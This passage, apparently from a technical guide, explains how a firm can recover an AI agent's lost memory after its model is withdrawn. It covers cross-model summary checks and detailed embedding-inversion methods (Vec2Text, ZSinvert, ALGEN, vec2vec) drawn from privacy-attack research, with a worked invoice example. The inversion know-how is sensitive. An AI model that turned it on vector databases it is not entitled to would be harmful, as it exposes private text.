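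The samples and the reader tests make a full private code look unlikely in the systems described here, but they can't rule out small shifts in meaning. The studies of MemAgent, Composer and RECAP report how well the models performed, but report no tests of whether people understood the memories. Cassano and Rush call Composer's summaries "human-readable", but that is their own judgement.

While its agent is still working, a firm can run a rough check. It gives the same summary to the agent's model and to another company's model, and asks both what they would do next and what they must not do. If only the agent's own model answers that it must not contact Harlan, the summary probably relies on something that isn't in its plain wording. Agreement is less conclusive, because both models might leave out the same rule. Once the agent's model is gone, the successor can still search the raw log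 for a recurring word such as "waiting" and see what the agent did each time after writing it.

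## Recovering text from vectors while the embedding model is available

Unlike summaries and notes, a vector record that has lost its payload contains no words, but a successor can often recover much of the text if they know which embedding model produced the vectors and can still send it new texts. This is realistic because a provider can withdraw the agent's model and keep selling the embedding model.

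The successor should look for the original text in the agent's raw log before trying to reconstruct it from vectors. An agent often saves a memory through a tool call, and the log may contain that call word for word. The successor can run passages from the log through the embedding model and compare the results with the stored vectors. If a passage matches a vector almost perfectly, it is the missing text, so the successor needs inversion only for vectors that no passage matches.

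### Counting the bits

The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?* points out that a short text takes up far fewer bits than its embedding. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, each token takes 15 bits to specify (2¹⁵ is 32,768), so a text of 32 tokens, or about 25 words, takes 32 × 15 = 480 bits. An embedding of 768 numbers with 32 bits each takes 24,576 bits, about fifty times as many.

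This shows only that inversion isn't ruled out. An embedding can hold up to 24,576 bits, but it may hold much less information about the text. A model that returned the same 768 numbers for every text would use just as many bits, and nobody could recover anything from them. Real embedding models also lose information. Many include a step that turns every negative number into zero, after which numbers that were different can no longer be distinguished. Two texts could therefore, in principle, have the same embedding.

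An embedding of 24,576 bits can hold at most 1,638 tokens at 15 bits each, so if every string of tokens were possible, some strings of 1,639 tokens would have to share an embedding. There must also be a limit for real documents, but it is higher because ordinary English is more predictable than random tokens and needs fewer bits.

Even if a short text has a unique embedding, the successor still has to find the text. There are 2⁴⁸⁰ possible strings of 32 tokens, a 145-digit number, so nobody can try them all.

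### How Vec2Text works

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced a method called Vec2Text that makes this search manageable. They studied inversion as a privacy risk, with a thief in mind who has stolen a vector database, but a successor can use the same method. It looks for the text whose embedding is closest to the stored one:

x̂ = arg maxₓ cos(φ(*x*), *e*)

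Here *e* is the stored embedding, *x* is a candidate text, and φ(*x*) is the embedding that the model gives this candidate. The result, x̂, is the candidate with the highest cosine similarity to *e*. Vec2Text works in four steps:

1. A model called the inverter reads *e* and writes a first guess.
2. The program sends the guess to the embedding model and gets back its embedding.
3. A second model, the corrector, reads the stored embedding, the embedding of the guess, the difference between the two, and the words of the guess. It then writes a new guess.
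4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3, up to 50 times. In the strongest version, it follows several guesses at once and keeps the ones closest to *e*.

The inverter and the corrector both learn from texts paired with their embeddings, which anyone with access to the embedding model can produce. Morris and colleagues used 5 million Wikipedia passages, cut to 32 tokens each, for GTR-base, an embedding model that is free to download. Their slowest training run took about two days on four graphics processors. They estimated that embedding 5 million documents of 70 tokens each would cost $35 at 2023 prices.

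One of their examples is a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist. The table shows how the date and place of birth changed from one guess to the next:

| Text | Similarity to the stored embedding | Date of birth | Place of birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess 1 | 0.85 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen |
| Guess 2 | 0.99 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland |
| Guess 3 | 0.99 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen |
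| Guess 4 | 1.00 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen |

Guess 4 is identical to the original. Guess 3 lacked only the comma in the date.

The method depends heavily on step 2. In one experiment, Vec2Text recovered 52.0% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, while a version whose corrector was not given the embeddings of its own guesses recovered 4.2%. So the successor needs the embedding model during the recovery as well as for training. The quality of the first guess matters much less. After 20 rounds, Vec2Text recovered 51.6% of texts when it started from the inverter's guess and 50.0% when it started from random tokens.

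### Longer and less familiar texts

The best-known result is that Vec2Text recovered 92.0% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly. Results were weaker for text-embedding-ada-002, an older OpenAI model, particularly with longer texts:

| Embedding model | Average length | Recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 92.0% | 99 |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 32 tokens | 60.9% | 96 |
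| text-embedding-ada-002 | 81 tokens | 8.0% | 84 |

Token F1 measures how many tokens two texts have in common, in any order, and is 100 when they contain the same tokens. At 81 tokens, the reconstructions still had most of the right words, but only about one in twelve matched the original text exactly.

Morris and colleagues also inverted texts unlike those in the training data. They recovered 66% of questions from the website Quora exactly, but these average only 16 tokens. For news and scientific texts of about 127 tokens, F1 was between 51 and 65. This drop seems to be due more to length than to unfamiliar material. At a little over 70 tokens, F1 was 86 for texts from the same collection as the training data and 83 for an unfamiliar collection of texts about climate. The researchers tested no text longer than 128 tokens, and an agent's notes can easily be longer.

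Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the experiments with the published inverters and correctors. They reproduced the main results, recovering 94.0% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages and 8.1% of the 81-token texts exactly. Some of their scores on unfamiliar texts were clearly lower, such as an F1 of 42.7 instead of 59.5 on one biomedical collection. They suspect that the original study used some unpublished models, and they found that it tested as few as 90 texts from some collections.

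They also found that an inverter works best on texts about as long as those it was trained on. The 32-token version for text-embedding-ada-002 wasn't available, so they used the version for up to 128 tokens. It recovered only 4.8% of 32-token texts exactly, compared with 60.9% for the shorter version in the original study. They have no clear explanation for this. A successor who trains an inverter should still choose training texts about as long as the agent's entries, and can estimate that length from records that still include their text. The firm's old emails and notes would probably be good training material because they use the same names and phrases.

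### Current commercial models

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text for two commercial embedding models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They included GTR-base for comparison. For each of five kinds of text, they tested 800 examples of 60 to 80 characters. The table gives the share that Vec2Text recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and stray spaces:

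| Kind of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| General instructions, reworded by a language model | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The 9.0% for GTR-base on Wikipedia is about a tenth of what Morris and colleagues reported for the same embedding model, although the texts here were shorter. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and followed one guess at a time. They also trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens, which may have made short texts harder to recover. The table therefore probably understates what a patient successor could recover. In the study by Morris and colleagues, following several guesses at once raised exact recovery for text-embedding-ada-002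 from 14.8% to 60.9% at 32 tokens.

The high score for health-related instructions may come from their repetitive wording. Many such questions begin "What are the symptoms of", and an inverter can complete a common phrase with little help from the embedding. The study had no control to show how much the embedding contributed. This also limits how far the figures apply to an agent's memory. If the payments agent wrote hundreds of entries in the form "Hold invoice … from … until …", an inverter trained on similar entries would probably learn the form quickly. But the successor can guess the form anyway, and needs the invoice number and the name, which change from one entry to the next.

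Code had the lowest exact recovery with all three models. Coding agents save commands, file paths and function names, and a single wrong character can make any of these useless. None of the samples was longer than two lines, so a whole saved script would probably be even harder to recover.

For text-embedding-3-small, the inverter took about 13 hours to train and the corrector about 48, on five graphics processors. The corrector learned from first guesses that filled 192 gigabytes of disk. Training took about as long for mistral-embed, and about 32 hours in total for GTR-base. This much training is practical for a firm with thousands of vectors to recover, but excessive for a dozen.

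### Wrong numbers behind a high score

The second guess about Nabo Gass had a similarity of 0.99, but the day and town of his birth were wrong. Swapping two digits, such as changing invoice 4471 to 4417, barely changes what a sentence is about, so its embedding barely changes. Because the similarity is a single number for the whole text, it can't show which word is wrong.

Other automatic measures have the same problem. Elaasar and Lopes calculated BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts and gives credit for words with similar meanings. General instructions reconstructed from text-embedding-3-small averaged 95.1 out of 100, although three quarters didn't match the original exactly. The study didn't measure how often names and numbers were correct.

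A similarity of exactly 1 is much stronger evidence. Morris and colleagues treat it as proof that the guess is the original, because they found no sign of different texts sharing an embedding. The successor can use this to tell exact reconstructions from approximate ones without knowing the originals. Two decimals are too few to check this, since 0.996 also rounds to 1.00. A provider's servers may also return slightly different numbers for the same text, so embedding one sentence several times first will show how much its score varies.

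The best figures for names come from hospital notes, which Morris and colleagues cut to 32 tokens. The notes had made-up names in place of the patients' real ones. Vec2Text recovered 94.2% of first names, 95.3% of last names and 89.2% of full names, even though it reproduced only 26.0% of the notes exactly. Some wrong names looked plausible, such as "Rhona Arpson" for "Rhona Arntson". The method did worst on detailed descriptions, such as specialist medical terms or the time a patient came off a ventilator.

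Passwords are a closer match for invoice and account numbers, because they often have little meaning. Seputis and colleagues tested 1,000 passwords at each of three difficulty levels, using text-embedding-ada-002. They recovered 36% of easy ones such as "sandy13", 22% of medium ones such as "huevos1998", and 4% of hard ones, which were longer and often random. They recovered none from GTR-base embeddings. In these tests, the password was the entire text. An account number in a memory entry shares its embedding with the other words, so recovering it could be harder. An international account number can also have up to 34 characters, which makes it more like the hard passwords.

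### Methods that need less preparation

If the successor has only a few hundred vectors, or can't spend days on training, they can use a method that doesn't need an inverter trained for that embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes one called ZSinvert, which builds a text one token at a time. An ordinary language model proposes likely next tokens, the embedding model embeds each extended text, and the program keeps the 30 texts whose embeddings are closest to the stored vector.

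The first pass starts from the prompt "tell me a story". Later passes ask the language model for a sentence similar to the best result so far. A correction model then reads the collected attempts and predicts the original text. The researchers trained this correction model once, in ten minutes, on attempts to invert one embedding model, Contriever. It also improved results for three other embedding models.

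On 32-token web passages, F1 was between 50 and 60. Each passage took about 90 seconds on one graphics processor, so 5,000 entries would take about five days. ZSinvert still needs constant access to the embedding model. With the study's settings, it can test up to 900 candidates for every token it adds. The study's four embedding models are all free to download, but the number of requests could become a problem with a paid service.

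The samples show what an F1 of about 50 can look like. In one passage, removing a 45-foot tree costs around $450. The reconstruction has both figures right but adds that removing a large tree "pays". In another passage, using a phone while driving in a school zone is prohibited. In the reconstruction, such a prohibition "is required", which makes an existing rule sound more like a proposal. The correct $450 is a single example, and none of the studies here measured how often inversion recovers amounts of money.

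Zhang and colleagues also inverted emails from the energy company Enron. They used a language model to grade the reconstructions, and 82% to 92% counted as revealing something about the original email. The test was lenient, because any information was enough to pass.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, reduced the number of requests by using a second embedding model on their own computer. The two models' embeddings aren't directly comparable, so the program learns a conversion between them while it works. It sends some of the candidate texts to the original embedding model and then looks for the matrix *W* that minimises

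Σᵢ ‖*e*ᵢ*W* − *ẽ*ᵢ‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

For each text *i* that the program has sent, *e*ᵢ is the local embedding and *ẽ*ᵢ is the original model's embedding. The first part of the formula is small when *W* accurately converts *e*ᵢ into *ẽ*ᵢ. The second part keeps the entries of *W* small so that *W* doesn't fit a few examples too closely. The program then uses *W* to estimate the original model's embeddings of candidates it hasn't sent. It also sends fewer texts at each step, for an average of about 2,180 short texts per vector.

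Zero2Text requires no training, but it needs live access to the embedding model, as well as a local language model and a local embedding model. On web passages embedded with text-embedding-3-small, its reconstructions contained roughly 38% of the original words. Using a different local embedding model raised this to 44%. Results on medical papers were about as good, so the method doesn't seem to depend much on the subject. It can output only the basic characters of an English keyboard, so it can't recover euro signs or accented letters.

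In one sample, Zero2Text recovered the name of BACnet, a communication standard for building equipment. But it left out the mention of the heating and ventilation industry and added a claim that BACnet is the most widely used standard in the field. A successor reading the recovered text couldn't tell that this claim wasn't in the original.

Zero2Text scored far higher than Vec2Text in this study, but Kim and colleagues trained Vec2Text on only 1,000 texts instead of millions. That comparison is reasonable for a thief who has to limit requests to the embedding model. A successor with ordinary access to the model can produce millions of training pairs and would probably do better with Vec2Text on a large store.

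Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, recovers text without sending requests to the embedding model. The method starts with blanks and fills in all positions in parallel, refining the whole text over eight passes. The same design works for any embedding model, but each model needs its own inverter, which Xiao trained on 2 million texts. For 32-token texts, between 75% and 81% of tokens were correct, depending on the embedding model. Even at 81%, about six of the 32 tokens are wrong, and the errors could affect important details such as an invoice number.

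| Method | Training for the particular embedding model | Use of the embedding model during recovery | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | Yes, on millions of texts | In every round | Nothing |
| ZSinvert | No | For every candidate | A language model and a reusable correction model |
| Zero2Text | No | About 2,180 short texts per vector | A language model and a second embedding model |
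| Masked diffusion | Yes, on about 2 million texts | None | Nothing |

The studies report different measures on different texts, so their scores don't give a reliable ranking of the four.

### Noise and rounding

The stored vectors may differ from what the embedding model returned. Some firms may add random noise to protect the text, and others round the numbers to save space.

Morris and colleagues added random noise to each of an embedding's 768 values. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced search quality by about 2%, but it cut Vec2Text's BLEU score, which measures how many short sequences of words match the original, to 13% of its former value. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 made search useless too. Seputis and colleagues found the same pattern.

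Geometry helps explain why noise of 0.01 matters so much to an inverter. Across 768 values, the noise has a total length of about √768 × 0.01 = 0.28, compared with 1 for the embedding. Random noise is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so the cosine similarity between the noisy and clean versions is about 1/√(1 + 0.28²), or 0.96. The correct text therefore scores only about 0.96 against the noisy embedding, and a successor can't rely on a score of 1 to confirm that it has found the right text.

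But the noise rarely favours one candidate over another, so the correct text should still tend to score highest. That may be why this noise level barely affected ZSinvert, which compares candidates directly. Its F1 for GTR-base fell from 54.4 to 53.8. On medical texts, the share of original words that Zero2Text recovered fell from 36% to 32% under moderate noise and to 18% under the strongest. So noise of this kind defeats an inverter trained on clean vectors, but other methods can still recover some of the text. A successor who knows how much noise the firm added could also train an inverter on vectors with the same noise. Morris and colleagues suggest this might work but didn't try it.

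Rounding vectors to fewer bits is called quantisation. With 8 bits, each number can take only 256 values, and an embedding of 768 numbers has 6,144 bits. That is still almost thirteen times the 480 bits of a 32-token text, so rounding doesn't make inversion impossible either. But when Seputis and colleagues tested it on five collections of texts, it made Vec2Text much less accurate. The BLEU score fell from 59.1 to 19.0 on one collection and from 35.9 to 27.3 on the least affected. Search quality hardly changed, so an agent's memory could have worked well while in use and still be hard to invert.

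Here too, the inverter had been trained on unrounded vectors. Seputis and colleagues expect that one trained on rounded vectors could recover some of the lost detail. A successor should first check whether the database or a backup has the original vectors. If neither does, they may be able to find the rounding method in the database settings and apply it to their own training data.

### The Harlan entry without its text

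The Harlan entry has 20 words, or somewhere between 25 and 30 tokens. That is within the range where Vec2Text has done best, although it is longer than the texts in the test of commercial models. Suppose the successor runs Vec2Text on its vector and gets this invented reconstruction, with a similarity of 0.99:

> Hold invoice 4417 from Harlan Ltd until the credit note for 1,680 euros arrives; do not email their accounts team.

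It reads perfectly well, and nothing in the wording suggests that both numbers are wrong. The experiments give some idea of which parts to trust:

| Words in the original entry | Chance of surviving inversion | Where to confirm them |
|---|---|---|
| invoice, credit note, email, accounts | High, because they are the subject of the entry | Correspondence with the supplier |
| Harlan Ltd | Fairly high, but it could come back as a similar name | The firm's list of suppliers |
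| 4471 | Doubtful | The list of unpaid invoices |
| 1,860 | Doubtful, and never measured for amounts | Harlan's emails about the credit note |
| Hold … until … arrives | The words may survive, but their relation could change | The finance director's message |
| do not | Unknown | The finance director's message, or the director |

The last row is the most worrying because losing the word "not" would turn the entry into an instruction to email the accounts desk, and none of these studies measured how often inversion preserves that word. If the successor can't find the original instruction, they should ask before contacting Harlan, regardless of the reconstructed text.

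The successor also has the firm's own records, which a thief usually lacks. They show that invoice 4417 belongs to a different supplier and that Harlan has three unpaid invoices. The successor can write three versions of the reconstructed sentence, one with each of Harlan's unpaid invoice numbers, and send them to the embedding model. The version whose vector is closest to the stored one is probably right. The successor can then test the amounts in Harlan's emails the same way, along with alternatives to "team", such as "desk" and "department".

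If one version reaches a similarity of 1, the successor has the entry word for word. If the best version stays at 0.99, at least one detail is still wrong, and its invoice number is only a clue. Without a list of invoices, the successor could try all 10,000 four-digit numbers. That would take about 300,000 tokens, which would have cost three cents at the 2023 price that Morris and colleagues quote. This method applies the same objective as Vec2Text to a much shorter list of candidates. None of the studies tried it with business records.

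Search needs only the vectors and the embedding model, so the successor can search for "Harlan payment on hold" and invert the closest records first. Similarity search could still miss a hold on another supplier. For a complete list, they would have to invert every vector, perhaps roughly at first, and then run more rounds of inversion on entries that seem to be about payments due soon.

Even an exact reconstruction recovers only what the agent wrote. If the agent copied the wrong invoice number into its memory, the reconstruction will contain the same wrong number, so the successor still has to check it against the invoice.

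## Recovering text when the embedding model is gone or unknown

Vec2Text and similar methods have to send new texts to the embedding model that produced the stored vectors. If the provider has withdrawn that model, or nobody recorded which one it was, a person can convert the old vectors to match those of a model that is still available. Text recovered this way often shows what an entry was about, but it is rarely accurate enough for someone to safely follow an instruction in it.

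### How embedding models disappear

OpenAI shut off its first generation of embedding models on 4 January 2024. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, customers had to move to text-embedding-ada-002 by then, and the company offered to pay for embedding their texts again. Records that had lost their text could not be embedded again. A forum post, *PSA*, reproduces a reminder that OpenAI emailed to customers who had used one of the old models in the previous 14 days. A firm whose agent had stopped running a month earlier might not have received it.

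Microsoft kept its versions of these models running for several months longer on its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft's *Legacy models* gives 14 June 2024 as the retirement date, while its *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* gives 5 July. A successor should therefore check whether another company still offers the model, and test it by sending it some text rather than rely on a published date.

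OpenAI doesn't appear to have released any of these models for download, so there is probably no open copy to fall back on. Models such as GTR-base are safer in this respect because a firm can keep its own copy. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026), researchers have trained local models that search nearly as well as the commercial ones they imitate. But the training has to happen while the original is still running, and an imitation that searches well doesn't necessarily produce the same vectors.

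A newer model can't simply replace the old one, because each model arranges texts in its own way. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared vectors that different models had produced for the same texts. When the models were built on different language models, the cosine similarity was between −0.03 and 0.04, as if the texts were unrelated. Searching for the matching vector among 8,192 candidates worked no better than chance.

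Three models in the study were built on the same language model, BERT. Their vectors for the same text had similarities of 0.38 to 0.68, and the closest candidate was the right one at least 99% of the time. A successor who knows the old model's name should try a close relative of it before anything more complicated.

### Converting vectors with the help of known texts

Some records may still have their text. The raw log may supply more if it contains the agent's requests to save a memory, along with the record's identifier or the exact time. The successor can run each text through a current model and pair the new vector with the old one. With enough pairs, they can work out how to convert the remaining old vectors into the current model's vectors.

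Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, did this in three steps:

1. They trained a generator to write texts from the embeddings of a small open model, FLAN-T5. This took 150,000 public texts and three hours on one graphics processor.
2. They used the pairs to calculate a matrix *W* that converts old vectors into FLAN-T5's.
3. They multiplied each remaining old vector by *W* and gave the result to the generator.

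The second step finds *W* much as Zero2Text does, by minimising

Σᵢ ‖*a*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ*W*‖²

where *v*ᵢ is the old vector of text *i* and *a*ᵢ is its FLAN-T5 vector. If *V* contains all the old vectors as rows and *A* contains the new ones, the solution is

*W* = (*V*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹*V*ᵀ*A*

This is ordinary least squares, the method for fitting a line through scattered points. If there are fewer pairs than numbers in an old vector, the inverse doesn't exist, so programs use a generalised inverse.

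Suppose both models produce only two numbers per text, and the successor has three pairs. The formula then gives a *W* with the rows (0.1, 1.1) and (1.1, 0.1), which roughly swaps the two numbers:

| Text | Old vector | New vector | Old vector converted with *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.1, 1.1) |
| B | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1.1, 0.1) |
| C | (1, 1) | (1.3, 1.3) | (1.2, 1.2) |
| Lost text | (2, 1) | unknown | (1.3, 2.3) |

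No matrix fits all three pairs exactly, so *W* is off by 0.1 on every number. For the lost text, the first number is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 1.1 = 1.3 and the second is 2 × 1.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.3. The generator would then write a text from (1.3, 2.3).

The researchers scored the results with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. Identical texts score 100, and random vectors scored 7 in this test.

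| Pairs | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 |
| 30 | over 20 |
| 1,000 | 38 to 46, depending on the old model |
| 2,000 to 8,000 | slightly higher |

Chen and colleagues call 1,000 pairs the optimum, meaning the best compromise between accuracy and the amount of data. More pairs help little because the generator is weak. It scored only 54 even with FLAN-T5's own embeddings, which need no conversion. A later method with 1,000 pairs would probably gain more from a better generator than from another 1,000 pairs.

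They should also hold back some pairs to test *W*. When *W* was fitted to 100 pairs or fewer, it converted the vectors in those pairs perfectly but did much worse on new ones. For text-embedding-ada-002, *W* has about 786,000 entries (1,536 × 512), so it can easily fit a few examples without learning a general rule.

Some firms protect their vectors by shuffling the numbers in each one. If every vector is shuffled the same way, *W* can undo the shuffle even if the successor doesn't know what it was. In one test with text-embedding-ada-002, shuffling lowered the score only from 38 to 34.

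The generator recovered details poorly. For OpenAI embeddings, its F1 score, which reflects both how many of the original details were recovered and how many of the recovered details were right, was 34 for names of organisations, 15 for plain numbers and 14 for dates. When one text advertised flights from Hermosillo in Mexico, the reconstruction changed the city to Las Vegas but kept the country as Mexico. Another sentence, about the review site TripAdvisor, was recovered almost word for word. It was stock website text, and the generator had been trained on the same collection of web pages, so it may have seen that sentence or a very similar one.

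Unfamiliar text is harder to recover. When Kim and colleagues tested the method on search passages and medical papers, using 1,000 pairs from general web pages, it scored only 14 to 16. The passage about BACnet came back as a description of an "Intelligent Storage Unit". Kim and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their result fits the original study, where scores also fell when the generator had learned from a different kind of text. A successor can partly avoid this by taking pairs from the same memory store and training the generator on the firm's own documents.

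Recovery also depends on the language of the notes. With text-embedding-ada-002 and a separate generator trained for each language, the scores were 24 for English, 23 for French, 21 for Spanish and 10 for German. A generator trained on a different language turned a French phrase meaning "an organic compound that contains only carbon" into the English "a chemical compound composed of carbon". This dropped the word "only", which could be the most important word in an instruction about payments.

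Conversion also removes the successor's best check, a similarity of exactly 1. With 1,000 pairs, vectors converted from text-embedding-ada-002 had an average similarity of 0.93 to the correct FLAN-T5 vectors, so even the right text wouldn't score 1. The successor could still compare the scores of three versions of the Harlan entry, each with a different invoice number, but conversion errors might consistently make a wrong one score highest. They would have to test this method on entries they already know before trusting it.

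### Converting vectors without any known text

If no record has its text and the log is gone, the successor has only vectors. Jha and colleagues developed a method called vec2vec for this situation. It assumes that different models place the same texts in similar patterns, even if the numbers differ. For example, entries about invoices will be close together in both models and far from entries about the lift. Matching the patterns is like lining up two maps of the same city that have no street names and may face different directions.

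Vec2vec trains a network to convert old vectors into a shared space and from there into the vectors of a known model. It needs a collection of vectors from each model, but they can come from entirely different texts. Call the conversion from old to new *F*, and the conversion back *G*. Training combines four goals:

- **Realistic results.** A second network tries to tell converted vectors from real ones, and the converter learns to fool it. The same contest takes place in the shared space.
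- **Reconstruction.** An old vector *x* that goes into the shared space and straight back out should return unchanged. If *R*(*x*) is the result, training reduces ‖*R*(*x*) − *x*‖².
- **A round trip.** An old vector should also survive conversion to the new model and back, so training reduces ‖*G*(*F*(*x*)) − *x*‖².
- **Preserved similarities.** The similarities among converted vectors should be consistent with those in the space they have moved to.

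The first goal isn't enough by itself, because a converter could turn the Harlan vector into a realistic vector for a note about the lift engineer. When the researchers removed any one of the round trip, the preserved similarities or the contest in the shared space, the share of vectors that landed closest to the right match fell from 91% to about 0%.

With all four goals, between 82% and 100% of vectors from unrelated models landed closest to the right one of 8,192 candidates. This could help a successor who has emails and documents but doesn't know which ones the agent saved. They could embed every passage with a current model and look for the one closest to each converted vector. However, the test texts were similar in kind to the training texts. On hospital records, between 1% and 60% of matches were correct. Payment notes could be just as hard, since hundreds may differ only in a name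 and a number.

The main obstacle for most successors will be the amount of data. The researchers normally used a million vectors from each model. They also tried smaller numbers of old vectors for one pair of models, while keeping a million from the known model:

| Old vectors | Closest to the right match |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 92% |
| 50,000 | 81% |
| 10,000 | 1% |

The invented payments agent has only several thousand entries in its memory, so vec2vec would almost certainly fail on them. A firm with many agents might have enough vectors if all the agents used the same embedding model.

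Training is also unreliable. In a test of 15 runs with unrelated models, only 3 reached 80% correct matches in the time allowed, compared with 14 for related models. The researchers trained several times and chose the best run, which they could identify because they had the original texts. A successor without any texts would find it hard to tell a good run from a bad one. Most full runs took between one and seven days, and one with a larger, newer model took twenty. The study included no commercial embedding models. A later paper, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), addresses the same problem using linear transformations, the kind of conversion that ALGEN uses.

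To recover words, Jha and colleagues combined vec2vec with ZSinvert, which can search for a text because the known model is still available. They tried this on 50 Enron emails, and for the best pair of models, 80% of the reconstructions revealed something about the original. One email began by listing trades for someone called John, and its reconstruction mentioned that "future transactions may await John G". Another said that an expense report was ready for approval. Its reconstruction mentioned an upcoming expense statement but omitted the approval, which is the part a successor would need.

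For the hospital records, they compared each converted vector with the embeddings of 2,673 disease descriptions and picked the ten closest, rather than trying to recover sentences. With unrelated models, at least one of the ten was correct for 9% to 36% of records. With the right model's own embeddings, the figure was 76% to 100%, so most of the loss came from the conversion. For related models, conversion sometimes lowered the figure, in one case from 83% with the original vectors to 68%.

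### Finding out which model it was

ALGEN and vec2vec work without the old model's name. The name is still useful to know, because if the model is available, the successor can use the more accurate methods that query it. The obvious places to look are the program's settings, its source code and the firm's bills from providers.

The length of the vectors also helps identify the model. Microsoft lists four lengths for its first-generation embedding models: 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 12,288 numbers. A length of 12,288 is unusual enough to be a strong clue. A length of 768 is a much weaker clue, because six of the 13 models that Raelijohn and colleagues tested produce vectors that long.

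Dates can narrow the list further. Both text-embedding-ada-002 and text-embedding-3-small produce 1,536 numbers by default, but OpenAI didn't announce the second until 25 January 2024, in *New embedding models and API updates* (2024). A record dated 2023 can't have come from it, unless someone embedded the text again later without changing the date.

If one text survives with its stored vector, the successor can use the pair to identify the embedding model. They send the text to each candidate model and compare the result with the stored vector. The right model should return almost the same numbers. Without such a pair, they could embed a few dozen emails about suppliers with each candidate and check whether any stored vectors are clearly closer to those emails than the rest are. With an unrelated model, all the similarities should be near zero. This test is less certain because a model closely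 related to the right one could also produce a convincing pattern.

Raelijohn and colleagues identify a model without seeing any vectors. Their method needs a search system that still works, the documents it searches, and a list of candidates that includes the right model. They send a question to the system, run the same search with each candidate and measure the overlap between the two sets of results:

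*J* = (documents in both sets) / (documents in either set)

If the system returns documents A, B and C and a candidate returns A, B and D, *J* is 2/4, or 0.5, and the candidate is probably the wrong model. If *J* is 1, the candidate stays on the list unless another question rules it out.

Of the 7,433 questions the researchers generated, 1,249 could each rule out every wrong candidate alone when the system returned three documents per search. With five documents, 4,547 could, because longer lists leave more room for differences. Even strings of random letters worked. The method still succeeded when a second model reordered the results, but it was much less effective when the system hid weak matches.

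This is useful when a firm rents a memory service that doesn't disclose its embedding model, and some records still have their text. It won't help if the search system stopped working when the model was lost. The raw log might make a similar test possible after the service has closed. If it contains the agent's old searches and their results, the successor can repeat those searches with each candidate model they can download. They would need most of the original texts, and the study didn't try this.

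### An attacker's success and a successor's failure

Chen, Jha, Raelijohn and their colleagues all study these methods as threats to privacy. The email test, like the earlier one for ZSinvert, counted any leaked information as a success. That is a reasonable standard for a stolen database, because a leaked name or illness can do harm even if the rest is wrong. But a successor has to know what to do next. The 80% score shows that a thief could learn something from 40 of the 50 emails, but it doesn't show that anyone could have answered even one of them correctly.

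An attacker can also choose among records. With the best pair of unrelated models in the hospital test, a thief with all 8,192 records would have at least one correct disease among the ten guesses for about 2,900 of them. That would be a serious breach even if the thief didn't know which guesses were right. The successor at the payments firm may need one particular entry, such as Harlan's invoice if it is due tomorrow, and good reconstructions of other entries won't help with that.

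The difference is clearest when the same entry is recovered to different degrees:

| What comes back from the Harlan entry | Value to an attacker | Value to a successor |
|---|---|---|
| The topic: supplier invoices | Shows which records to look at | Shows which records to look at |
| An attribute: a payment is on hold | Reveals a possible dispute | A reason to delay payment and ask |
| A name: Harlan Ltd | Reveals who is involved | Shows whose correspondence to read |
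| "Email Harlan's accounts desk about the credit note" | Reveals nearly everything | Dangerous, because it reverses the ban |
| The exact entry | Reveals everything | Usable after a check against other records |

Each row is better for an attacker than the one before, but the fourth is worse for the successor than the first three because it looks complete enough to act on. None of these studies measured how often a reconstruction preserves a prohibition, a condition or a deadline.

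A record's topic is still useful to a successor. They can sort thousands of converted vectors by similarity to phrases such as "payment on hold" or "do not contact", then check the dates in the payloads, which may survive even if the text doesn't. If a record from 14 April at 09:12 seems to be about a supplier's invoice, they can read the firm's email from that morning, where the finance director's message may still contain the full instruction.

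## Dealing with state that is encrypted or was never text

An embedding is hard to read, but it came from a sentence that the successor can try to recover. Some agents leave state that gives a successor even less to work with. The provider may have encrypted it so that only its own servers can decrypt it, or the agent's program may have saved numbers from inside the model that were never text.

### Encrypted compaction items

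A developer who builds an agent on OpenAI's service can set a limit on prompt length. When the prompt passes the limit, OpenAI's servers compact the history and return an encrypted item, which the program sends back with later requests. OpenAI describes the item in its developer guide as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable".

Some of the history can stay readable alongside the encrypted item. The guide states that the compacted prompt may include items from before the compaction, but doesn't specify which. According to an older version of the documentation, which a developer quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, the service kept every user message word for word and replaced the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning with the encrypted item.

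If the payments agent ran under those rules, a successor could still read the finance director's message of 14 April, which contains both the hold and the ban. The agent's promise to pay within five days would be inside the encrypted item, because the agent made that promise in an email it sent with a tool. The successor would have to find the email in the sent mail.

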